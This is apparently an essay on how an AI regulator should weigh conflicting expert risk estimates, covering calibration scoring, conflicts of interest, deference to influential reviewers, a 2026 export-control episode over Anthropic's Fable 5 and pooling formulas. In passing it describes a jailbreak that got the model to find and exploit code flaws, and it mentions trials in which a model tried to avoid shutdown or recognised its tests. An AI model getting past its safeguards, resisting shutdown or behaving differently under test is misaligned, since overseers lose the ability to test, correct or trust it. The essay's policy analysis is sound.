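Experts' **interests** are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover, and a regulator can require experts to disclose them. According to Goldman, **track records** may be the best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could not check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. People who repeatedly get such predictions right must know something that others do not. Goldman admits that jurors can seldom discover the track records of trial witnesses. A regulator has more time and could create a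 record by testing its experts.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether novices can reliably form better-justified opinions by judging the people who testify. This is a reason for the regulator to check disputed facts itself whenever it can, and to use these tests of credibility for the facts it can't check.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way of testing experts that is now known as the classical model. As Colson and Cooke describe it, the analyst asks each expert target questions, which the decision depends on, and calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not know them. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable for calibration, because experts answer them no better than other people and the results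 do not predict performance in the expert's own field.

For each quantity, the expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If these are well judged, the true value will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles 90% of the time. The analyst then calculates two scores.

The first is for **calibration**, which Cooke now prefers to call statistical accuracy. It is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were correct would do this badly by bad luck. With ten questions, a good expert should expect one true value to fall outside the 90% range. The probability of three or more misses is 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. (The full score also takes account of how the answers fall on either side of the median.)

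The second score is for **information**, and narrower ranges score higher. An expert who says that between 3% and 90% of a population has been exposed to a hazard may well be right, but has told the analyst very little.

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero, and the others get weights in proportion to the product. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores do, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving precise estimates.

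Colson and Cooke describe a panel on the damage that invasive species do to the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions, on topics such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, before the government published the figures. Only two of the specialists received any weight.

| Expert or combination | Calibration score | Combined score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 35% |
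| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.124 | 65% |
| Expert 9 | below 0.00000001 | below 0.00000001 | 0 |
| All nine, equally weighted | 0.044 | 0.014 | – |
| Experts 2 and 6, weighted by performance | 0.928 | 0.240 | – |

Expert 9 had the highest information score on the panel's target questions, meaning the most confident estimates, but also the worst calibration, so a regulator that favored confident experts might have listened to Expert 9 first.

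*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies of expert judgment, on subjects that include volcanoes, air traffic control, terrorism and the doses at which biological weapons harm people. All 516 experts had been chosen as specialists in their fields, but only 133 had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

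Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since average calibration was slightly worse (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights). Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ by luck alone. The real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck.

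This is good evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others. But Cooke, who invented the method, took part in these evaluations, which rest almost entirely on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later learned the answers to the target questions in only two of 45 early studies and none of 33 more recent ones. The method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

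### Track records and unprecedented events

Colson and Cooke consider expert judgement suitable only for some questions. An ideal question is how toxic a new substance is to humans, which scientists could measure in principle and can relate to existing measurements, such as its toxicity in animals. If an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, there may be nobody with any skill at predicting it. Misuse and loss of control both depend partly on behaviour, including that of a kind of system that does not exist yet.

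AI risk researchers have started to borrow from these methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives its experts simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question them about their reasoning. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) scores experts on whether they report more uncertainty when they are further from the group's consensus. It also found plain mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for a risk factor and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave identical estimates for easy and hard tasks. Such checks can expose carelessness, but a score based on consensus would penalise a confident dissenter who was right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, still lists calibration against known outcomes as an unsolved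 problem.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

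Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and superforecasters did so by more. Across four AI benchmarks, domain experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved, and superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely. This is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts of AI capabilities. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts of extinction, because AI could improve quickly without causing extinction.

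The test was small, with thirty-eight questions over three years, many of them about energy or weapons, so a relationship may still appear when more questions resolve in 2030. A deeper problem with using ordinary forecasts to judge people's views of rare disasters is that individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule would also predict no catastrophe every year, and would be right until one happened.

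Nor will waiting settle the matter. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% a year and a pessimist puts it at 2%. Three years without a catastrophe favour the optimist only slightly:

0.999<sup>3</sup> / 0.98<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.06

It would take about 156 quiet years for the evidence to favour the optimist by 20 to 1.

Calibration questions can still help the regulator judge reviewers' estimates of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. The regulator could ask reviewers to predict the results of red-team attacks and novice trials before it publishes them. If the results repeatedly surprise a reviewer, the regulator has reason to discount that reviewer's estimates of those steps. Good predictions do not show that the same reviewer's probability of human extinction is reliable.

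### Conflicts of interest and manufactured doubt

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone lied, since companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, and a sincere researcher can still make a series of small choices that favour the sponsor. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because other experts in the field will then confirm the error. For example, a research community may habitually exaggerate the strength of its findings to attract funding. Critics could make that accusation against both AI companies and AI safety researchers.

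The tobacco industry did much more than produce biased studies of its own products. Miller describes how, from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, tobacco companies paid for research and advocacy denying that smoking causes lung cancer and that passive smoking is harmful. To delay regulation, they only needed the public to think that scientists still disagreed.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, try to say when dissent of this kind damages science. They argue that a financial motive is not enough, because researchers who want money or fame often do good work, and because it is hard to prove that someone has no interest in the truth. Instead, they hold that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if it meets all of these conditions:

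1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

Miller finds that the tobacco case meets all four conditions. Smokers and people near them became ill and died, the research was dubious, and the companies kept the profits while the public bore most of the harm. Biddle and Leuschner add that, in society as it is now, such dissent makes scientists waste time on bad objections and makes them afraid to state their conclusions. Their main example is climate science, where a US congressman used a flawed criticism of one temperature graph to demand years of records from the graph's authors.

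De Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reply that the criteria philosophers have proposed for identifying bad dissent are flawed, and that attempts to counter it can make matters worse. Miller sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who call childhood vaccines unsafe, act against drug companies' interests, so their dissent does not meet the third condition even though it is plainly harmful. The second condition is also hard to apply, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken the rules.

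Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions are sufficient for harm, so the missed cases make the criteria less useful but do not refute them. Miller proposes judging dissent instead by whether the process behind it was politically legitimate, whether it spreads the risks of error fairly, and whether its standards of evidence fall within a workable range. To apply the first two criteria, an AI regulator would have to decide political questions before hearing the evidence. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* drops agendas and severe consequences from the definition and identifies the core problem as skewed science that reaches the public effectively.

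The third condition is also flawed as a test for approval decisions because it screens only the optimists. A regulator using it to judge credibility could identify a company's scientist who plays down a danger, but never a campaigner who invents one.

Judging particular studies would be better. Biddle and Leuschner discuss research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that resembles oestrogen. Some industry-funded studies that found no harm used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Miller describes a researcher who found that almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe. In both cases, a critic could identify the fault without knowing anyone's motives, because the design made an unwelcome result unlikely.

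The regulator should ask both AI developers and their critics for the complete set of trials and the plan they made beforehand, because either could present selective evidence. A developer might test a model only with requests it already knows the model will refuse. A critic might run 1,000 trials and publish only the one in which the model tried to avoid shutdown.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer at the company seeking approval holds $2 million of its shares and puts the risk at 0.05%. The engineer is competent and may know the model better than anyone outside the company, but is not independent. If the engineer put the risk at 10% instead, many people would find the estimate more convincing because it would seem to go against self-interest. Yet critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger to raise their valuations, so the regulator cannot be sure whether the shares give the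 engineer a reason to understate the risk or to overstate it. The regulator should therefore not count the engineer's probability as an independent estimate, whether it is high or low. It should treat the engineer's observations and test logs as evidence and have somebody without a stake check them.

A university researcher may say that a model is dangerous without ever having used it. Goldman compares expert disputes to a trial in which two eyewitnesses disagree, where a juror can at least find out whether each was at the scene. By that test, the researcher is not yet credible on how the model behaves. The researcher may still be entirely credible on whether the company's tests could have detected the danger, since that depends on the test design. If the company's refusal to grant access is the only obstacle, the regulator should arrange it, because otherwise companies could disqualify their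 critics by denying them access.

A retired accountant with no AI training might have an excellent record of predicting elections and wars. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop thought such forecasters might match specialists on some questions, but doubted they would on highly technical ones. The accountant could be credible on how often people attempt mass attacks, and could do well on calibration questions about AI after reading the same briefing as everyone else. Without good results on those questions, the accountant is not credible on whether a model has learned to deceive its testers. The decision to count or exclude such forecasters can matter a lot, since most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters.

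A virologist with 30 years' experience can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, so they are credible on that step of a misuse scenario. That experience doesn't qualify them to judge loss-of-control risks, such as whether a model would resist correction, though a regulator might forget this if the virologist is famous. The virologist might also misjudge misuse if they don't know what current models can do. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study thought that useful estimates need people who understand both AI and the field at risk, and that such people are rare. Until there are more of them, the regulator could have a virologist and a red-teamer make the estimates together.

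### One filter for optimists and pessimists

A regulator can turn these tests into a filter and apply it separately to each expert and each question:

1. **Question.** The regulator states the event, the period and the step in the scenario that it wants the expert to judge.
2. **Competence.** The expert shows relevant work on that step or does acceptably on calibration questions. Everyone who answers the same question faces the same standard.
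3. **Access.** The expert has seen the evidence that the question requires, or the regulator supplies it.
4. **Reasons.** The expert explains the estimate, provides complete results for any study behind it, and names a finding that would change it.
5. **Interests.** The expert discloses employment, shares, funding and public campaigning. If there is a large stake, the regulator uses the expert's evidence but does not count the estimate as independent.
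6. **Origin of the view.** The expert says what they checked personally. The regulator treats people who merely repeat one source as a single view.

The credibility filter applies the same tests regardless of how high a risk estimate is or how many people share it. To ensure this, the regulator can have staff assess experts' competence and interests before seeing their estimates. Experts' reasons are harder to judge blind because they usually reveal the conclusion, so staff can ask themselves whether they would have accepted an argument of the same quality for the opposite view. The regulator should also publish how many high and low estimates it excluded, and why. Outsiders could then question any imbalance, though it would not prove bias, since one side may have weaker candidates.

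In the five-reviewer example, A's view counts as credible because of six weeks of testing, and the minister's trust is irrelevant. B and C count as separate views only if they looked for faults in A's work. D needs evidence of how quickly users have broken similar safeguards, and E needs evidence that this model could recognise its tests. The regulator should include D and E only if they can supply that evidence, regardless of how alarming or cautious their views are.

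## Deferring to the most influential reviewers

Once a regulator has excluded the experts who are not credible, the remaining ones may still disagree. In the five-reviewer example, the minister would then simply follow Reviewer A, as always. An official could defend this habit with an argument that has four premises:

1. Someone accountable has to make the decision.
2. The influential reviewers see confidential or classified evidence that other experts cannot see.
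3. Their influence reflects their competence.
4. Consulting more people costs time and adds noise.

The official concludes that the regulator should do what its influential reviewers advise. This conclusion depends on all four premises. Accountability is only a reason to have one decision-maker. Secret evidence and competence are reasons for that person to trust A, but a minister who trusts A could still ask D and E what they think, unless asking them does more harm than good.

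### Objections to the four premises

A minister who approves a model that then helps somebody shut down a power grid cannot blame colleagues, whereas each member of a panel of 20 experts could blame the other 19. This accountability settles who should decide, but it has little bearing on whose evidence that person should hear. A judge, for example, can decide a case alone after hearing both sides. A minister who always follows the same influential reviewer has also passed the decision to somebody whom voters cannot remove. A minister who hears ten conflicting views can justify almost any decision by citing one of them, but can reduce that danger by explaining in writing which view prevailed and why.

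The case for deferring to reviewers who have seen secret evidence is harder to dismiss. A regulator cannot publish a working method of getting past a model's safeguards for comment, because it would help attackers. But nobody outside the circle of people with access can tell whether the evidence is strong, and the minister can't easily tell either without hearing from someone who has the same access as A and disagrees. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, which is a reason to keep the circle small, but the regulator could still give one of the places to a credible critic. Secret evidence also bears on only some questions. An intelligence agency may know which groups want to attack a power grid, but that does not help it judge whether a model behaves differently under test, which was Reviewer E's worry.

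The claim that influence reflects **competence** is the most doubtful premise. The best defence is that reviewers can earn their influence. If ministers keep advisers whose advice turns out well and drop the others, the ones who last will tend to be good. However, this process needs feedback, and a reviewer who underestimates the risk of a catastrophe will usually get none. Suppose A approves ten models that each carry a 2% risk, twice the regulator's limit. The chance that all ten turn out to be harmless is

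0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 82%

A would then probably have a perfect record, and a great deal of influence, after making ten mistakes.

The worry about noise is valid but limited. Suppose A's estimates of some quantity are typically off by 1 unit, and the other four reviewers make independent errors. The table gives the typical error (standard deviation) of three rules, first if the others are much less accurate than A and then if they are just as accurate.

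| Rule | Others typically off by 4 | Others typically off by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight all five equally | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| Give A 80% and the others 5% each | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Following A alone beats a plain average only if the others' errors are more than about 2.4 times as large as A's. Even then, giving the others a little weight works better than ignoring them, provided their errors are independent.

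The cost in **time** depends on whether the model is already in use. Suppose a month of consultation before release would cost the company and its customers $200 million, and has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 billion of damage. The expected saving is $500 million, so the delay is worth it. After release, the delay itself may be dangerous. An official who receives a serious warning on Thursday may be right to act on Friday, on the advice of whoever is available. This is the best case for deference, but it justifies only a temporary order, and the official can consult more widely once the model is offline. (The revised FRONTIER Act would put limits on emergency orders.)

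### The June 2026 order and the export controls on Anthropic

The United States government tried something close to the deference rule in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. The director bases this decision on classified tests of the models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

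An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had already stepped down as the White House's AI czar, was instrumental in getting Trump to hold the order back. Sacks dropped his opposition when the period was cut to 30 days. So a person with no official role in reviewing models may have affected how much time the reviewers would get.

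The government took much stronger action before the new process had started. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. On the night of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials about a report in which its researchers had "jailbroken" the model, or got past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

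That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He did cite export laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

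The most detailed public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

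Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask. As an outside specialist who saw the evidence, she has a good claim to credibility on this question. However, Anthropic chose to show her the report and may not have shown it to anyone who would have been more alarmed.

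Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, gave the government's fullest defence in testimony to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and he said the law did not require them to for this kind of letter.

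Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left little time for a new evaluation. The government may have relied on older tests, since Anthropic says US officials helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. The clearest public statement of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers came to think highly of the safeguards that had not satisfied its senior officials.

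The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks" and reserved the right to change the terms. Four days later, the government lifted the controls on both models. By then, Anthropic had trained an automated filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. The Miami Herald reported Lutnick's announcement that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the process was supposed to involve no licensing.

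### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In OpenAI's case, the government acted before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had cited security concerns and asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. Formally, OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it had just seen the consequences for a competitor that refused one.

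By early August, officials had also finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but they did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials briefed selected companies, which had seen a draft and sent back edits, but did not let them scan or photograph the final text. According to people briefed on the meetings and cited in another Axios story, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models, but not open ones, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

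The organisation Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Outsiders may also have lost a source of technical evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* mentions reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model evaluations.

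These events give little support to the idea that influence reflects competence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes who had influence in mid-June. Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, and the letter to Anthropic restored his standing. Bessent was in conflict with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent's side thought Cairncross had been too slow. A regulator following the deference rule would have needed some other way to choose between influential people who disagreed.

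Shifts in officials' influence inside the White House over one week are a poor measure of anyone's ability to judge a cyber risk. The officials may still have had technical advice that the public doesn't know about.

### Criticism and defence of the 2026 process

Critics on the left and the right reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it mainly worries about abuse. Under secret rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other's. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's because the president's family had invested in the rival. The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory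 disclosure and judicial review.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI but considers the informal system "somehow worse" than formal licensing, because a company cannot really contest the outcome. It also complains that there was no public standard for a safe model and no report of an evaluation led by experts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get a model approved. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, blamed a failure to hire the necessary experts and called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

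If these critics are right about the facts, they have a strong reply to the argument from accountability. The public knows that Lutnick signed the letter, but without knowing his reasons, it cannot judge whether he decided well. The rules might also favour the firms that helped to write them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order names AI developers as the government's only outside partners in designing the framework. The order also never defines a "trusted partner".

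The process has had some defenders. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order. That seems right, and the test would be useful under any rule for handling disagreement. A Semafor columnist suggested that the government was not hiding its evaluation method, because it did not really have one yet, and compared the situation to the early days of aviation. This makes the secrecy look less sinister, but it also weakens the case for deference, because reviewers' privileged access is worth less if they have not yet worked out how to use it.

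The public record does not show that the decision of 12 June was wrong. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a report of weak safeguards on its public version deserved a fast response. The government may also have had evidence that it could not release. But outsiders cannot confirm that the decision was right, and the officials have not yet earned the trust that deferring to them would require.

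In all these cases, the government's stated concerns were about security, and the order's classified tests measure only cyber capabilities. An expert who feared loss of control would have had no obvious role in the process, however good their evidence.

### The FDA's approval of eteplirsen

In June 2026, it was unclear whose judgement represented the government's expert view. The FDA faced a similar difficulty ten years earlier, when its scientists disagreed about eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease, which mostly affects boys, destroys the muscles and usually kills in early adulthood. Patients lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. The manufacturer, Sarepta, hoped the drug would help some patients make a shortened form of dystrophin.

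The main trial had only 12 boys. In a later trial, the average amount of dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks. The law allowed the FDA to grant accelerated approval if this increase was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In April 2016, a committee of outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that Sarepta had not shown this. Seven members also voted that the company had not shown that the drug worked, while three voted that it had and three abstained.

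The FDA's review team also opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled them. She argued that the agency should be flexible about a rare and fatal disease, and that nobody knew how small an increase in dystrophin might help. Ellis Unger, a senior official on the review side, appealed against her decision. He thought the increase was too small to matter and that approval would give families false hope. The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, agreed with him about the evidence, but Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016. Two years later, the European Medicines Agency refused to authorise it.

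Califf did what the deference rule recommends, and he had respectable reasons to, since Woodcock had decades of experience and formal authority over drug approvals. But the reviewers who had worked most closely with the data disagreed with her, so her influence was a poor guide to what the agency's specialists thought. Advice to defer to the experts would not have helped Califf, because he had to decide whether to defer to Woodcock or to the team she had overruled.

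The FDA published the main memos from both sides, so anyone can compare Unger's objections with Woodcock's reasons and decide who had the better argument. No comparable record exists for Fable 5. Regulators can defer to influential reviewers and still publish the arguments afterwards, although for AI models they would have to remove details that could help an attacker.

The comparison is limited because the FDA's dispute was about whether a drug worked. If Woodcock was wrong, patients who already had a fatal disease took an expensive drug that did little for them, and the agency could still withdraw it. The patients or their parents could also refuse treatment. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and no regulator could undo it. Woodcock's case for flexibility therefore does not apply to frontier models.

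### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees, but it usually does. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined votes between 2010 and 2021. The agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. It approved the drug after 97% of favourable votes and withheld approval after 67% of unfavourable votes.

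Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined a wider range of decisions on medical products in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. They found that the FDA disagreed with its advisers in 22% of cases between 2008 and 2015, and that it was more restrictive than they were in three quarters of those disagreements. The two studies give different impressions of which way the agency leans when it departs from the advice, probably partly because they cover different decisions and years.

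Zhang and colleagues also found that the agency was more likely to go against a committee whose members were divided. This is sensible because a 7 to 6 vote gives the agency less guidance than a 13 to 0 vote. But it also means that we can learn little about the hard cases from overall agreement rates. A regulator could follow its advisers 88% of the time and still let one senior official decide whenever the experts were split. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that either side was correct, since the FDA's staff and its advisers examine much of the same evidence.

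### Marsh and deference by the courts

American law gives agencies considerable freedom to choose between conflicting experts. The leading case is *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), about a dam the Army Corps of Engineers was building at Elk Creek in Oregon. Opponents wanted the Corps to revise its environmental study because of two new documents: a memo in which state biologists warned of harm to fish, and a soil survey that suggested the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted. The Corps examined both documents, had independent experts check the memo, and concluded that it did not need a new study.

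The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Corps. It held that when specialists disagree, an agency may "rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge would have found the other side more persuasive. The Court had already ruled in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency would have a strong claim to the same deference when it estimates the risk from a new AI model.

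The courts have set limits on this deference, some of them in *Marsh* itself. The agency's experts must be qualified and their opinions reasonable, and judges must examine the record carefully to see whether the agency made a reasoned decision. The Corps won largely because it had investigated the objections. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court rejected a regulator's decision to drop a car safety rule, because the regulator had not properly considered requiring airbags. An agency must connect the evidence to its choice and cannot ignore an important part of the problem. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), it must also defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers come up with later.

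Judges do not give the same deference to an agency's reading of the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that they must decide for themselves what a statute means. A court could accept the Commerce Department's view that Fable 5 was dangerous and still rule that letting a foreigner use it is not an "export". The Harvard Law Review essay calls the department's legal basis "novel and uncertain", because a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or code. On 23 June, a company filed a lawsuit making a similar argument.

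The limits on scientific deference would probably have done little to restrain Lutnick. They come mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies in court, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from its judicial review provisions. A challenger can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but would find it much harder to get a court to examine whether the technical evidence was sound. If Congress creates a licensing system for AI models, its decision on whether to allow ordinary judicial review could matter more than how the new law describes the role of experts.

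*Marsh* also does not show that a regulator should defer to its most influential reviewers. The Court was explaining why judges, who are not scientists, should hesitate to overrule an agency that employs scientists. A regulator with its own scientists lacks that reason to defer when it compares experts. In the five-reviewer example, a court applying *Marsh* would probably let the minister approve the model on A's advice if the minister had considered D and E's objections and could explain why they failed. It would probably also let the minister refuse on the advice of D and E, who are qualified too.

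## Combining credible views into one risk estimate

A regulator that consults several credible experts has to turn their answers into one decision. The example with five reviewers used a plain average of their estimates. Two other formulas are equally defensible, and one of them can give a risk estimate 40 times lower from the same answers.

### Three formulas applied to one panel

Suppose five credible experts estimate the probability that approving a model will lead to a catastrophe. They all answer the same question about the same period, and they say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

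The **linear pool** is the weighted average of the estimates. With equal weights it gives

*P* = (0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 + 20) / 5 ≈ 4.2%

The regulator could also use unequal weights, such as those from Cooke's calibration tests.

The **median** is the middle estimate, here 0.1%, when the regulator puts the estimates in order. If the number of experts is even, the median is the average of the two middle estimates.

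The **geometric mean of odds** takes more steps. The regulator turns each probability into odds, *o<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), so that 20% becomes 0.25, or 1 to 4. It multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

*O* = (*o*<sub>1</sub> × *o*<sub>2</sub> × … × *o<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

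The five odds multiply to about 2.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The fifth root is about 0.003, so the pooled risk is 0.3%.

To decide, the regulator also has to compare the benefits of approval with the risk, as the revised FRONTIER Act would require. Suppose approval brings society 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If *P* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of approval is 1 − 100*P*, which is positive only if *P* is below 1%.

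| Formula | Pooled risk | Expected value of approval | Pooled risk without the 20% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.2% | −3.2 | 0.3% |
| Median | 0.1% | +0.9 | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | +0.7 | 0.1% |

The regulator refuses the model if it uses the average and approves it if it uses either of the others. Under the average, the most worried expert alone determines the outcome, since any estimate above about 3.8% from that person would have led to a refusal. Under the geometric mean of odds, the same expert would have to estimate the risk at 99% for the regulator to refuse the model. A rule based only on the worst credible estimate would give that expert even more power than the average does.

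Choosing the average over the median changes the decision here only if the harm from a catastrophe would be between about 24 and 1,000 times the benefit of approval. Both lead to approval below that range and refusal above it. But people who disagree about the risk may well disagree about this ratio too.

### Arguments for and against each formula

The main argument for the average comes from elementary probability. Suppose the regulator thinks one of the five experts has the right theory but has no idea which. The expert who puts the risk at 20% then has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, so the combined estimate is at least 4%, even if the other four all say zero. Anyone who prefers a lower figure has to explain why the worried expert is less likely than the others to be right.

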